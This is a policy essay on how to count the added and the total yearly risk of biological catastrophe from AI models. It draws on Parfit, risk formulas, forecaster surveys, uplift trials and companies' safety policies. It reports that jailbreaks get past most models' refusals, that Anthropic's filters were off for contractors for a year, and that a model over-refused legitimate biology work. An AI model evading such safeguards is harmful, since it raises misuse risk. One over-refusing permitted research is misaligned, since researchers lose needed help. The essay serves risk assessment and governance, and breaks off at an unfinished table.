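The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that it is a mistake to ignore tiny effects when they fall on very many people.

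His conclusion applies to small marginal risks. In the invented example, the newest model adds 2 in a million to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the model adds 20 expected deaths a year, even if a trial was too small to detect the added risk.

Shrader-Frechette agrees that tiny harms count, but thinks Parfit made the problem harder by writing about pain, which raises the question of whether pain can get worse without anyone noticing. She would instead ask whether an act increases the probability of harm, which is also a better question for AI models. She also warns that people can escape blame for a joint harm by denying that the other acts took place. Between 1951 and 1962, nuclear tests exposed about 400,000 American servicemen to fallout. The government argued that the further exposures needed to cause harm had not occurred, and by her account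 courts had compensated only ten men. A developer whose model is dangerous only in combination with others could offer a similar defence.

Interchangeable models are a harder case, because adding one more may have no effect. Parfit describes a similar case, in which two men shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed. In 1984 he thought that each man acts wrongly because of what they do together, and that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of the single act. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, defends the point that it is a real question whether only an act's own effects can make it right or wrong, and that the answer is not self-evident.

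Parfit then changed his mind. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argues that we never need to appeal to the effects of a group of acts. He imagines people pouring water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. While there is room in the cart, every pint gives each man a little more to drink, which is reason enough to add it. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes it overflow, so there is no reason to add it. The effect of each extra pint may shrink gradually as the cart approaches that point. On this view, a developer whose model adds nothing to the risk does no wrong through the effects of releasing it.

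Parfit also asks whether the source of the existing harm matters. Suppose the torture machines are already half switched on, either because other torturers have pressed their buttons or because lightning has struck. He thinks the objection to pressing one more button is the same in both cases. If so, an added risk of 2 in a million is equally bad whether the existing risk of 150 in a million comes from rival models or from cheaper laboratory equipment. This supports using a post-AI baseline to judge a single decision.

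In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had also rejected crediting each member of a group with a share of what the group does. A developer with a Shapley value of 0.06 points may feel obliged to withdraw its model, even though this would not lower the risk. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would be the better choice if it cost the same and lowered the risk by 0.02 points, even though it has nothing to do with the developer's share.

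Developers can't use this as a general excuse, because they seldom know that their contribution is zero. Parfit judges people by what they had reason to believe when they acted. If holding back requires no sacrifice and there is even a slight chance that enough others will do the same, everyone ought to hold back, because it can only help. An AI company does sacrifice something by holding back, and Parfit treats such cases as coordination problems, in which the right choice depends on what others can be expected to do.

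Developers partly create those expectations themselves. Parfit notes that if the two gunmen agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely and was wrong to agree. Companies can do something similar without an agreement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers take their competitors' future models into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A company that announces an early release because it believes its rivals are about to release gives them the same reason to hurry. In the example with five interchangeable models, withdrawing one model does not change the yearly risk, but if its developer also persuades the other four to withdraw theirs, the risk falls from 0.6% to 0.3%.

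## Converting uplift into a yearly risk of a biological catastrophe

A trial can show that people with a model succeed 2.5 times as often as people without it, but that ratio is not a risk. It leaves out how many people try, how often they would have succeeded anyway and how many others would die. Anterola and colleagues put the missing pieces together in a standard formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

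An analyst estimates the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe from each kind of attack and adds up the results, once with AI and once without. The difference between the two totals is AI's cumulative contribution.

This new, invented example uses much higher risks than the published estimates below. Suppose that without AI there are 10 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that a success kills a million people. The expected harm is 10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year, although only about one attempt a century succeeds and nobody dies in the other years. AI then raises the number of attempts by half and multiplies the chance of success by 2.5. The latest model contributed the last step of the increase in the chance of success, raising it by a tenth.

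| Models available | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| All except the latest | 15 | 0.227% | 34,100 |
| All | 15 | 0.25% | 37,500 |

The cumulative contribution of AI models is 27,500 expected deaths a year, and the latest model accounts for about 3,400 of them. The latest model's contribution is below a tolerance of 5,000 expected deaths a year, but the cumulative contribution exceeds it.

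Uplift trials measure only the chance of success, not whether AI leads more people to try, because the organisers assign the task. An analyst who used the trial's ratio of 2.5 and left the number of attempts at 10 would find an increase of 15,000, little more than half the true figure of 27,500. The extra attempts would add 5,000 at the original chance of success, and another 7,500 because AI makes them more likely to succeed too.

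### Why the weakest stage matters

An attack succeeds only if every stage of it succeeds. Anterola and colleagues distinguish six stages, from the first idea to avoiding detection, and multiply their probabilities of success. Each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

In such a product, doubling the chance of passing any one stage doubles the chance of overall success. But if people already pass a stage 80% of the time, their chance of passing it can rise by a quarter at most. Suppose that 80% of the groups in the example could write a workable plan without AI, and that 1 in 800 of those would manage everything else. Their overall chance is 0.8 × 0.00125 = 0.1%. If AI made every plan perfect, the chance would rise to only 0.125%, so a model can greatly improve people's written plans and still add little to the risk. If AI doubled their chance of getting through the laboratory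 work, the overall chance would rise to 0.2%.

Anterola and colleagues also describe a complication with the opposite effect. At some stages an attacker has several possible routes and fails only if all of them fail. Two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, give a combined chance of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so an analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the risk.

### Righetti's estimate for lone attackers

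In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Righetti (2025) puts estimates into a formula of this kind. He considers only the risk that "lone wolves" release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people, so his result covers only part of the total risk. By "lone wolves" he means individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

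He starts with the number of people who could afford an attempt, then asks how many of them could make a virus and how many would want to. Where the table has two figures, the second applies if AI reaches the ability level described below.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | People with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
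| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

Righetti then allows for obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police. He gives a released virus a 20% chance of causing an epidemic and assumes an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. This puts the baseline risk at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

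Some of these inputs are much better supported than others. Official statistics show how many people have degrees, and natural epidemics give an idea of the death toll, but the number of people who would attempt an attack is mostly a judgment. Righetti assumes that people attempt epidemic terrorism about as often as Americans try to assassinate their president, roughly once a year per 10 million people. Public records may miss most plots. They show about one ricin incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to cause one.

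The second figures in the table describe a future AI that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it would have to enable an extra 10 in every 100 people with a science degree to make an influenza virus within three months. It would also have to help such people write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that if AI passed both tests and nobody added safeguards, the risk would rise to 1.05% a year, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. If AI could also help people find new viruses capable of causing a pandemic, the risk would be 1.3% a year, and the epidemics would be deadlier.

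In the first scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have little training, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try than trained biologists. The sevenfold increase depends on his assumption that people without PhDs would become twice as willing to try once they knew AI could help them. Without that assumption, his central inputs give a four- to fivefold increase.

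He also tested how the inputs combine. When he raised only the laboratory success rate of people with science degrees, to 10%, the yearly death toll stayed below 10,000. When he raised only their willingness to try, to one in a million, it stayed below 33,000. When he made both changes, it passed 100,000.

These results need some adjustments before they can serve as an estimate of AI's cumulative contribution. Righetti's baseline is the world of early 2025, which already had capable chatbots, so the difference leaves out whatever risk they had already added. In the first scenario, he also assumes that an epidemic kills the same number of people with and without AI, which leaves out any lives that AI might save by speeding up vaccine development.

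His yearly death tolls, 2,000 without the new AI and 14,000 with it, are medians from his simulations, although he calls them expected deaths. A small chance of an enormous epidemic pulls the average far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as many of his inputs do, the averages are about four times as high as the medians, and the new AI adds about 50,000 expected deaths a year rather than 12,000.

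Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year without the new AI and 0.6% with it. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is only weak support.

### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people for the final probability directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

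Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, according to a memo from the Forecasting Research Institute. This does not necessarily mean that the experts' estimate is now 1.5%.

o3's test result does not seem to have raised forecasts fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts some months after the result, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. However, the participants were not the same as in the earlier survey, and the question also covered outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars of damage. People who imagine AI reaching a distant milestone early may also imagine that it has become far more capable in other ways, so the 1.5% was probably not an estimate of the risk implied by the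 test score alone.

Williams and colleagues also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. Even then, the estimate fell to 0.4% if the leading models were closed and well protected against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The real benefit could be smaller, because people would keep the open-weight models they already have even if future models were closed.

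The later survey comes closest to converting trial results into risk. Parry and colleagues asked participants to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices described earlier, and to say how various results would change their minds. The median forecast was that 12% of the novices without AI and 27% of those with it would complete three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%.

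Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the study with newer models found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%. These forecasters therefore expect a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to go with roughly a doubling of the risk.

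| Source | Event | Yearly risk at baseline | Yearly risk with more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | A lone attacker causes an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Williams and colleagues | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | People cause an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

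The rows are not directly comparable. Parry and colleagues count laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so their baseline is too high for deliberate catastrophes alone. The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' study, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Every figure in the last column depends on a hypothetical ability or trial result. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much the models of late 2026 have already added to the yearly risk.

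### Why Anterola and colleagues gave no number

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to cyberattacks and biological attacks, but produced a figure only for cyberattacks. For those, they could use estimates of worldwide losses and a test in which models attempt a complete 32-step network intrusion. In biology, they could not observe any of the three terms, because sophisticated attacks almost never happen, nobody has seen the full series of stages succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can refine their guesses, but they lack the attack data to check them.

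*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, because even if the risk had been 1% a year since ChatGPT appeared, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would have been 96%. At 0.15% a year, it would have been 99.4%. These chances are so close that four years without a catastrophe is very weak evidence for either of Righetti's two scenarios over the other.

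Anterola and colleagues then looked for a test that could stand in for real attacks, but found none that left room for models to improve, had support beyond the company that designed it, and covered every stage. The Virology Capabilities Test covers only part of the process. Anthropic's uplift trials cover more, but other companies use different methods and outsiders cannot repeat the trials. Experts have also not estimated how much AI helps at each practical stage, which is the input the formula needs most.

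Righetti's work is still useful, because he wanted to inform a discussion, whereas Anterola and colleagues wanted a common limit that auditors could check. A range of 0.15% to 13% may be enough to justify spending money on DNA screening, but if the limit were 1%, two honest auditors could use that range to reach opposite verdicts.

### Is laboratory skill the real barrier?

Some researchers doubt that AI has added much risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence on the models of that time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. None of the studies comparing a model with the internet had shown a statistically significant uplift. The paper also argued that finding information is only an early step, and that an attacker also needs specialist training, equipment and materials. It cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary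 skills and access.

If attackers are held back by a lack of skill and materials, AI's cumulative contribution is small, and a baseline from before 2022 gives nearly the same answer as a current one. In the invented example, perfect plans would raise expected deaths from 10,000 to 12,500 a year, so AI as a whole would add 2,500, which is within the tolerance of 5,000. This holds only if AI doesn't lead many more people to try. If attempts also rose by half, AI would add 8,750 expected deaths a year, which is above the tolerance, even if it gave no help with laboratory work.

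Brent and McKelvey of RAND think that models can put much of the necessary skill into words. But their study tested only the quality of the models' instructions, and Peppin and colleagues relied mainly on studies of written plans. Neither shows whether people with an AI adviser can do the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had access to a fully equipped laboratory. More than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the three core tasks. Lack of skill was therefore a barrier for novices, and the models of mid-2025 did not remove it.

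However, people with models in the trial were more likely to reach each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked except one, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Righetti estimates that only a third of would-be attackers who put in one month of work would continue for three, so speed could matter. A model that helps people make progress before they give up can raise their success rate even if they could eventually have learned the same things without it.

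Bad advice also caused some of the failures. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, a mistake that better models may not make. In the computer-based trial mentioned earlier, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the best help available. Both problems could shrink without any improvement in the novices' manual skills.

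The trial did not test the second half of the sceptical argument. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a laboratory and materials, so their results cannot show how often an attacker would fail for lack of either.

In Righetti's estimate, trained biologists account for about 70% of the baseline risk, but almost nine-tenths of the increase from AI comes from people without a PhD, most of whom would have to learn laboratory skills. If AI doubled the trained biologists' success rate and helped nobody else, the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to about 0.26%, rather than to 1.05%. Even if the sceptics are right about novices, AI could therefore still add some risk by helping people who already have laboratory skills.

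The evidence so far favours the sceptics when it comes to novices using models from mid-2025, but it is much less clear that the sceptics have the better case for later models. Anterola and colleagues think that the practical barriers still hold but are weakening, partly because some new systems combine AI with smart glasses and robots to guide laboratory work in real time. The forecasters who had seen the trial's results expected only a slow rise in the share of novices with AI who would succeed, from 7% in a 2026 repeat to 11% in 2030. But forecasters have a poor record here. They underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

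Some of the newest trials do not address the question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 trial in which novices spent five hours writing a plan with one of two AI models but did no laboratory work. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be far more informative.

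## Deciding whether to release a model

AI companies decide whether to release a model using the capability thresholds in their safety policies, because nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly risk that could be compared with a limit. Some companies define the threshold partly by comparison with other models, so a model that only matches its rivals may never count as dangerous. Others keep the threshold fixed and let the comparison affect only the safeguards. Outsiders learn more when the threshold is fixed, because the company has to admit that its model is dangerous before it can argue for weaker safeguards.

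As of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published such policies. At least six of them took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. The table shows these six companies' policies at that time.

| Company | Version | What the company considers | What this can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe could happen without this particular model | Whether the model reaches the threshold |
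| Microsoft | February 2025 | Uplift beyond current tools, including open-weight models | Whether the model counts as having a dangerous ability |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Uplift beyond public research and existing tools | Whether the model reaches the threshold |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Whether a rival has an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards | The safeguards |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Whether a rival has passed, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards |
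| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Whether similar public models have weaker security | The protection against theft of the weights |

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so an assessor needs the version in force on the day of the release.

### Thresholds that depend on other models

Under Meta's policy, a model is "critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model. In the earlier example, any one of five interchangeable models doubles the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.6%. Once all five are available, an attacker who loses access to one can use another, so none of them is critical. If they are released one at a time, the first might be critical on its release day, but it would stop being critical once the second appeared, even though it would be just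 as dangerous as before. On a literal reading, even the first would not be critical, because a catastrophe could happen without any AI.

The test gives the opposite result for models that are dangerous only in combination. If an attack needs two models, removing either one would prevent it, so both are critical. In both cases, the result depends on what other developers have released. Meta could avoid this by asking how much less likely the scenario would be without its model and all others of similar ability. For the five interchangeable models, the answer would be 0.3 percentage points, whichever of them Meta had made. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that it is unclear how Meta applies its test in practice.

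Microsoft explicitly includes open-weight models in its baseline, so the measured uplift from a given Microsoft model shrinks as open-weight models improve. The comparison with this baseline is only one part of what Microsoft calls a holistic assessment, so it does not necessarily determine whether a model is released.

Amazon could remove the ambiguity in "existing tools" by stating in its policy that the term excludes other AI models. Its large uplift trial did use a baseline without a chatbot.

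### Safeguards that depend on other models

OpenAI's policy of April 2025 has a section titled "marginal risk", which the first version, from 2023, lacked. If another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this is the case and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

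The requirement to stay stricter than the rival stops two companies that both adopt it from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4, but a rival with the same requirement could not then use that as a reason to drop to 2, because it would have to stay above 4. However, a single company without the requirement can still pull every other company down to just above its own level.

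Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but still said that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry applies them. It may also lower its security against theft if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

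A post-AI baseline probably makes the most sense for theft, since stealing a model achieves little if anyone can download an equally good one. However, "publicly available" could also describe a model that people can use only through a company's website. That model's safeguards would still be in place, whereas a thief could remove them from stolen weights. Google DeepMind's argument therefore works for rival models with open weights but much less well for closed ones.

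Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Its first safety levels compared a model with search engines and other non-AI tools. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a much broader exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its addition to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic would thus cite its small marginal risk to justify weaker safeguards and the large total risk to justify regulation. But it could relax its safeguards immediately, while regulation might take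 years or never come. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to stay stricter than the other developer.

### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect that July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This version no longer includes the 2024 clause.

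Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections against known biological weapons, and expects this to meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, probably with security near the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic does not commit to doing this alone, but it does plan to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Marginal reasoning is therefore most likely to affect its decisions about novel weapons, where the possible harm is greatest.

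Anthropic's policy has three provisions on how the company may use marginal analysis. The company promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish more of its reasoning, including how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its conclusion, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal analysis plays a major part in the decision, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy need to approve it.

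These provisions make it harder to use a small marginal risk as an undisclosed excuse for releasing a model. But the duty to publish more applies only if Anthropic has judged the industry-wide risk to be high, so a company that underestimates that risk would not have to explain how it compared itself with its rivals.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has a partly fixed baseline. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without such a baseline, a developer could argue that its new model replaces nobody, because last year's model had already made the specialist unnecessary. Anthropic gives no baseline in its threshold for known weapons, which refers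 only to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

A company that keeps its baseline fixed can still change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also used to refer to models that could "significantly help" attackers. Anthropic changed this in May 2026, saying that the new wording better reflected the threat it was concerned about, and released Mythos 5 in June. In August, it reported that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Its models might therefore have met the old threshold.

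Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but thinks they should need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a particular model is about to cross a threshold. A company that changes a threshold could at least report how its current models would have fared under the old one.

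### Anthropic's two risk reports

Most companies' policies describe how they would use a comparison with their rivals, and Anthropic also publishes the results. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" on both a marginal and an absolute basis. It rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

The report defines marginal risk as what Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models. It defines absolute risk as the risk that AI would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Absolute risk is useful for testing whether the company's behaviour would be acceptable if every developer did the same. It differs from AI's cumulative contribution to risk, because real developers vary in how careful they are.

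Suppose that in the invented example, where AI has raised the risk from 120 to 152 in a million, removing one careful company's models would lower it to 151. If every developer were equally careful, the risk would be 123. The company would correctly report a marginal risk of 1 and an absolute risk of 3, although AI has added 32. Most of the 32 comes from less protected models, such as open-weight ones, which neither figure counts. In the same report, Anthropic wrote that widely known jailbreaks could get around most AI models' refusals unless the models had filters like its own.

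Anthropic's rating for known weapons depended heavily on filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The company thought its stronger models might already have reached the threshold for known weapons. But it knew of no public jailbreak that had worked across the whole field since it introduced stronger filters in May 2025. It had found some privately, through a programme that pays people to look for them, and fixing these took longer than it had hoped.

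Anthropic published its next report in August 2026. According to a news report on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, again with substantial uncertainty about novel ones. It also corrected its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low".

That correction concerns the models that Anthropic had in February, so no new model can explain it. The company had discovered that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had hired them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with basic training. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records that would normally have alerted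 reviewers.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything these people had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, but that other such gaps were now more likely to exist.

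The search is reassuring, though it could have missed someone who disguised their purpose. No comparison between models would have found the gap, and this matters more to an assessor than the search result. If a developer estimates risk only when it releases a model, and tests that model with its safeguards off, it will not learn from those assessments that 50,000 people can use the previous model without filters.

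The ratings are also too coarse to show gradual change. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low in both reports, even though between them it released Mythos 5, for which it called that risk higher than for any previous model. Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so the choice between them is partly intuitive. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part of the February report, on automated research, and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its "very low" rating there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the reports but had not done so by August, according to The Next Web.

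### What a company needs to know about its rival

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* accepts marginal risk as a generally sensible measure but criticises using competitors as the baseline. A company that justifies weaker safeguards by comparison with a rival must be right about the rival's model, the rival's safeguards and the effect on total risk. If it were 80% sure of each judgement and the three were independent, it would be only 51% sure of all three.

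A company that relies on a rival's publicity may overestimate the capabilities of the rival's model, because developers like to advertise strong results. It may also underestimate the rival's safeguards, because developers keep some secret and others are not visible in a model's answers. Both mistakes make weaker safeguards on the company's own model look more justified than they are, and competitive pressure gives the company a reason not to check carefully. Developers could reduce these mistakes by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, although this is not routine.

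Even if a company is right about the rival, the total risk from misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) question whether attackers would know about the rival's model, since they may use the best-known one. The researchers think switching is probably easy in most cases, but that attackers would probably gain something from using both.

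An invented example shows how much these conditions matter. As in the previous section, ten groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI and 0.25% with it. One company's model has strict safeguards, while a rival's equally capable model has none. Six of the groups use the rival's model. The other four know only about the safeguarded model and get no help from it.

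| Situation | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
| The company keeps its safeguards | 6 × 0.25% + 4 × 0.1% = 0.019 |
| The company removes them | 10 × 0.25% = 0.025 |
| It removes them, and using both models raises the chance to 0.3% | 10 × 0.3% = 0.030 |

Removing the company's safeguards would raise the risk by almost a third, even though the company could truthfully say that the same help was already available elsewhere. The increase would be more than half if the two models work better together, and zero only if every attacker already uses the rival's model and gains nothing from a second one.

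Safety standards could erode suddenly if one developer dropped its safeguards and several others followed to avoid a disadvantage. OpenAI's promise to announce any such change would at least make this visible. Standards could also erode gradually if many companies each made changes too small to count as "meaningful". Announcements would help less with this, since a company may see nothing worth announcing.

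Other industries rarely accept this kind of argument. GovAI's researchers find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor has had more fatal accidents. They mention a partial exception in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add relatively little risk if several already do. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so a careless one does not set the standard for the others.

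Courts may not accept the argument either. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes a hypothetical worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. The mines resemble the five interchangeable models. A company that protects a model against a risk and later weakens the protection would also find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

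### The case against acting alone

The companies reply that one developer's caution cannot keep the world safe. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to work on safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

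Both sides therefore worry that the least careful developer will have too much influence, but they disagree about how rivals would react. A company's restraint achieves little if rivals would quickly offer what it withholds. But if rivals would take a company's weaker safeguards as permission to weaken their own, relaxing those safeguards does more harm than the company's own models would cause. Neither Anthropic nor GovAI's researchers offer measurements of these reactions, and both could occur at once.

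Anthropic's argument is strongest for long pauses and very expensive security. It is much weaker for safeguards on a model that the company releases anyway, because it can use these without losing its place at the frontier. For example, Anthropic has used its biological filters since May 2025 and has remained a leading developer. GovAI's researchers add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

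Such safeguards also hinder legitimate research. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it passed too many legitimate requests to a weaker model. The company therefore planned to give trusted researchers special access, which seems better than relaxing the filters for everyone.

Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on competitors but call for more caution rather than less. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own models until it can match their overall level of protection. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay them until it can make a strong case for safety.

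However, Anthropic defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not trigger either promise. If a competitor introduced a clearly better biological safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay a release.

### Questions for a claim of "no significant increase"

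A company that releases a model will often say that it does not significantly increase biological risk. An assessor can test the claim with these questions:

- What is the increase measured from? The company should answer both for people who have no AI and for people who have the best models already available. If it gives only one answer, the assessor should ask for the other.
- How large would an increase have to be to count as significant, and could the tests have detected it? "Small" and "meaningful" have no agreed size, so a claim without a number is almost impossible to refute.
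- Has the company changed the threshold, the tests or the marking since its last model? If so, it should also report the result under the old rules.
- If the argument relies on a rival's model, who tested that model and its safeguards? The company should also explain what would happen to attackers who don't use the rival's model now.
- Could every other developer truthfully make the same claim? All five developers of interchangeable models could, after their models had doubled the risk.
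- How many releases have relied on such a claim since anyone last measured the whole difference from a world without AI? After several, the company should repeat that measurement or explain why an old one still holds.
- Does the claim cover everyone who can reach the model? Contractors, employees and customers with special access may all use it without the safeguards that the public gets.
- Who approved the release, and what result would have made them refuse? If they cannot name one, the tests probably had little effect on the decision.

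## Setting a limit on the total

A developer that honestly answers these questions accounts only for its own models, and nobody is responsible for the combined risk from all developers' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that a gradual rise in that total is more likely to go unnoticed if no regulator or other body monitors it.

Even proposals for stricter laws tend to leave this gap. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that the US government require every large developer to publish a risk report on its own models at least every six months. One option in the proposal would let a government agency stop a developer's further releases if its models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Neither measure would require anyone to add up the risks reported by different developers.

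### A nuclear rule that uses both counts

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already considers added risk and total risk together. A power plant's operator often needs the NRC's approval to change how it runs the plant, for instance to test some valves less often. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how it weighs the risk a change would add. The main measure is the yearly chance of serious damage to the reactor's core.

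| Added chance of core damage (in a million per reactor per year) | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
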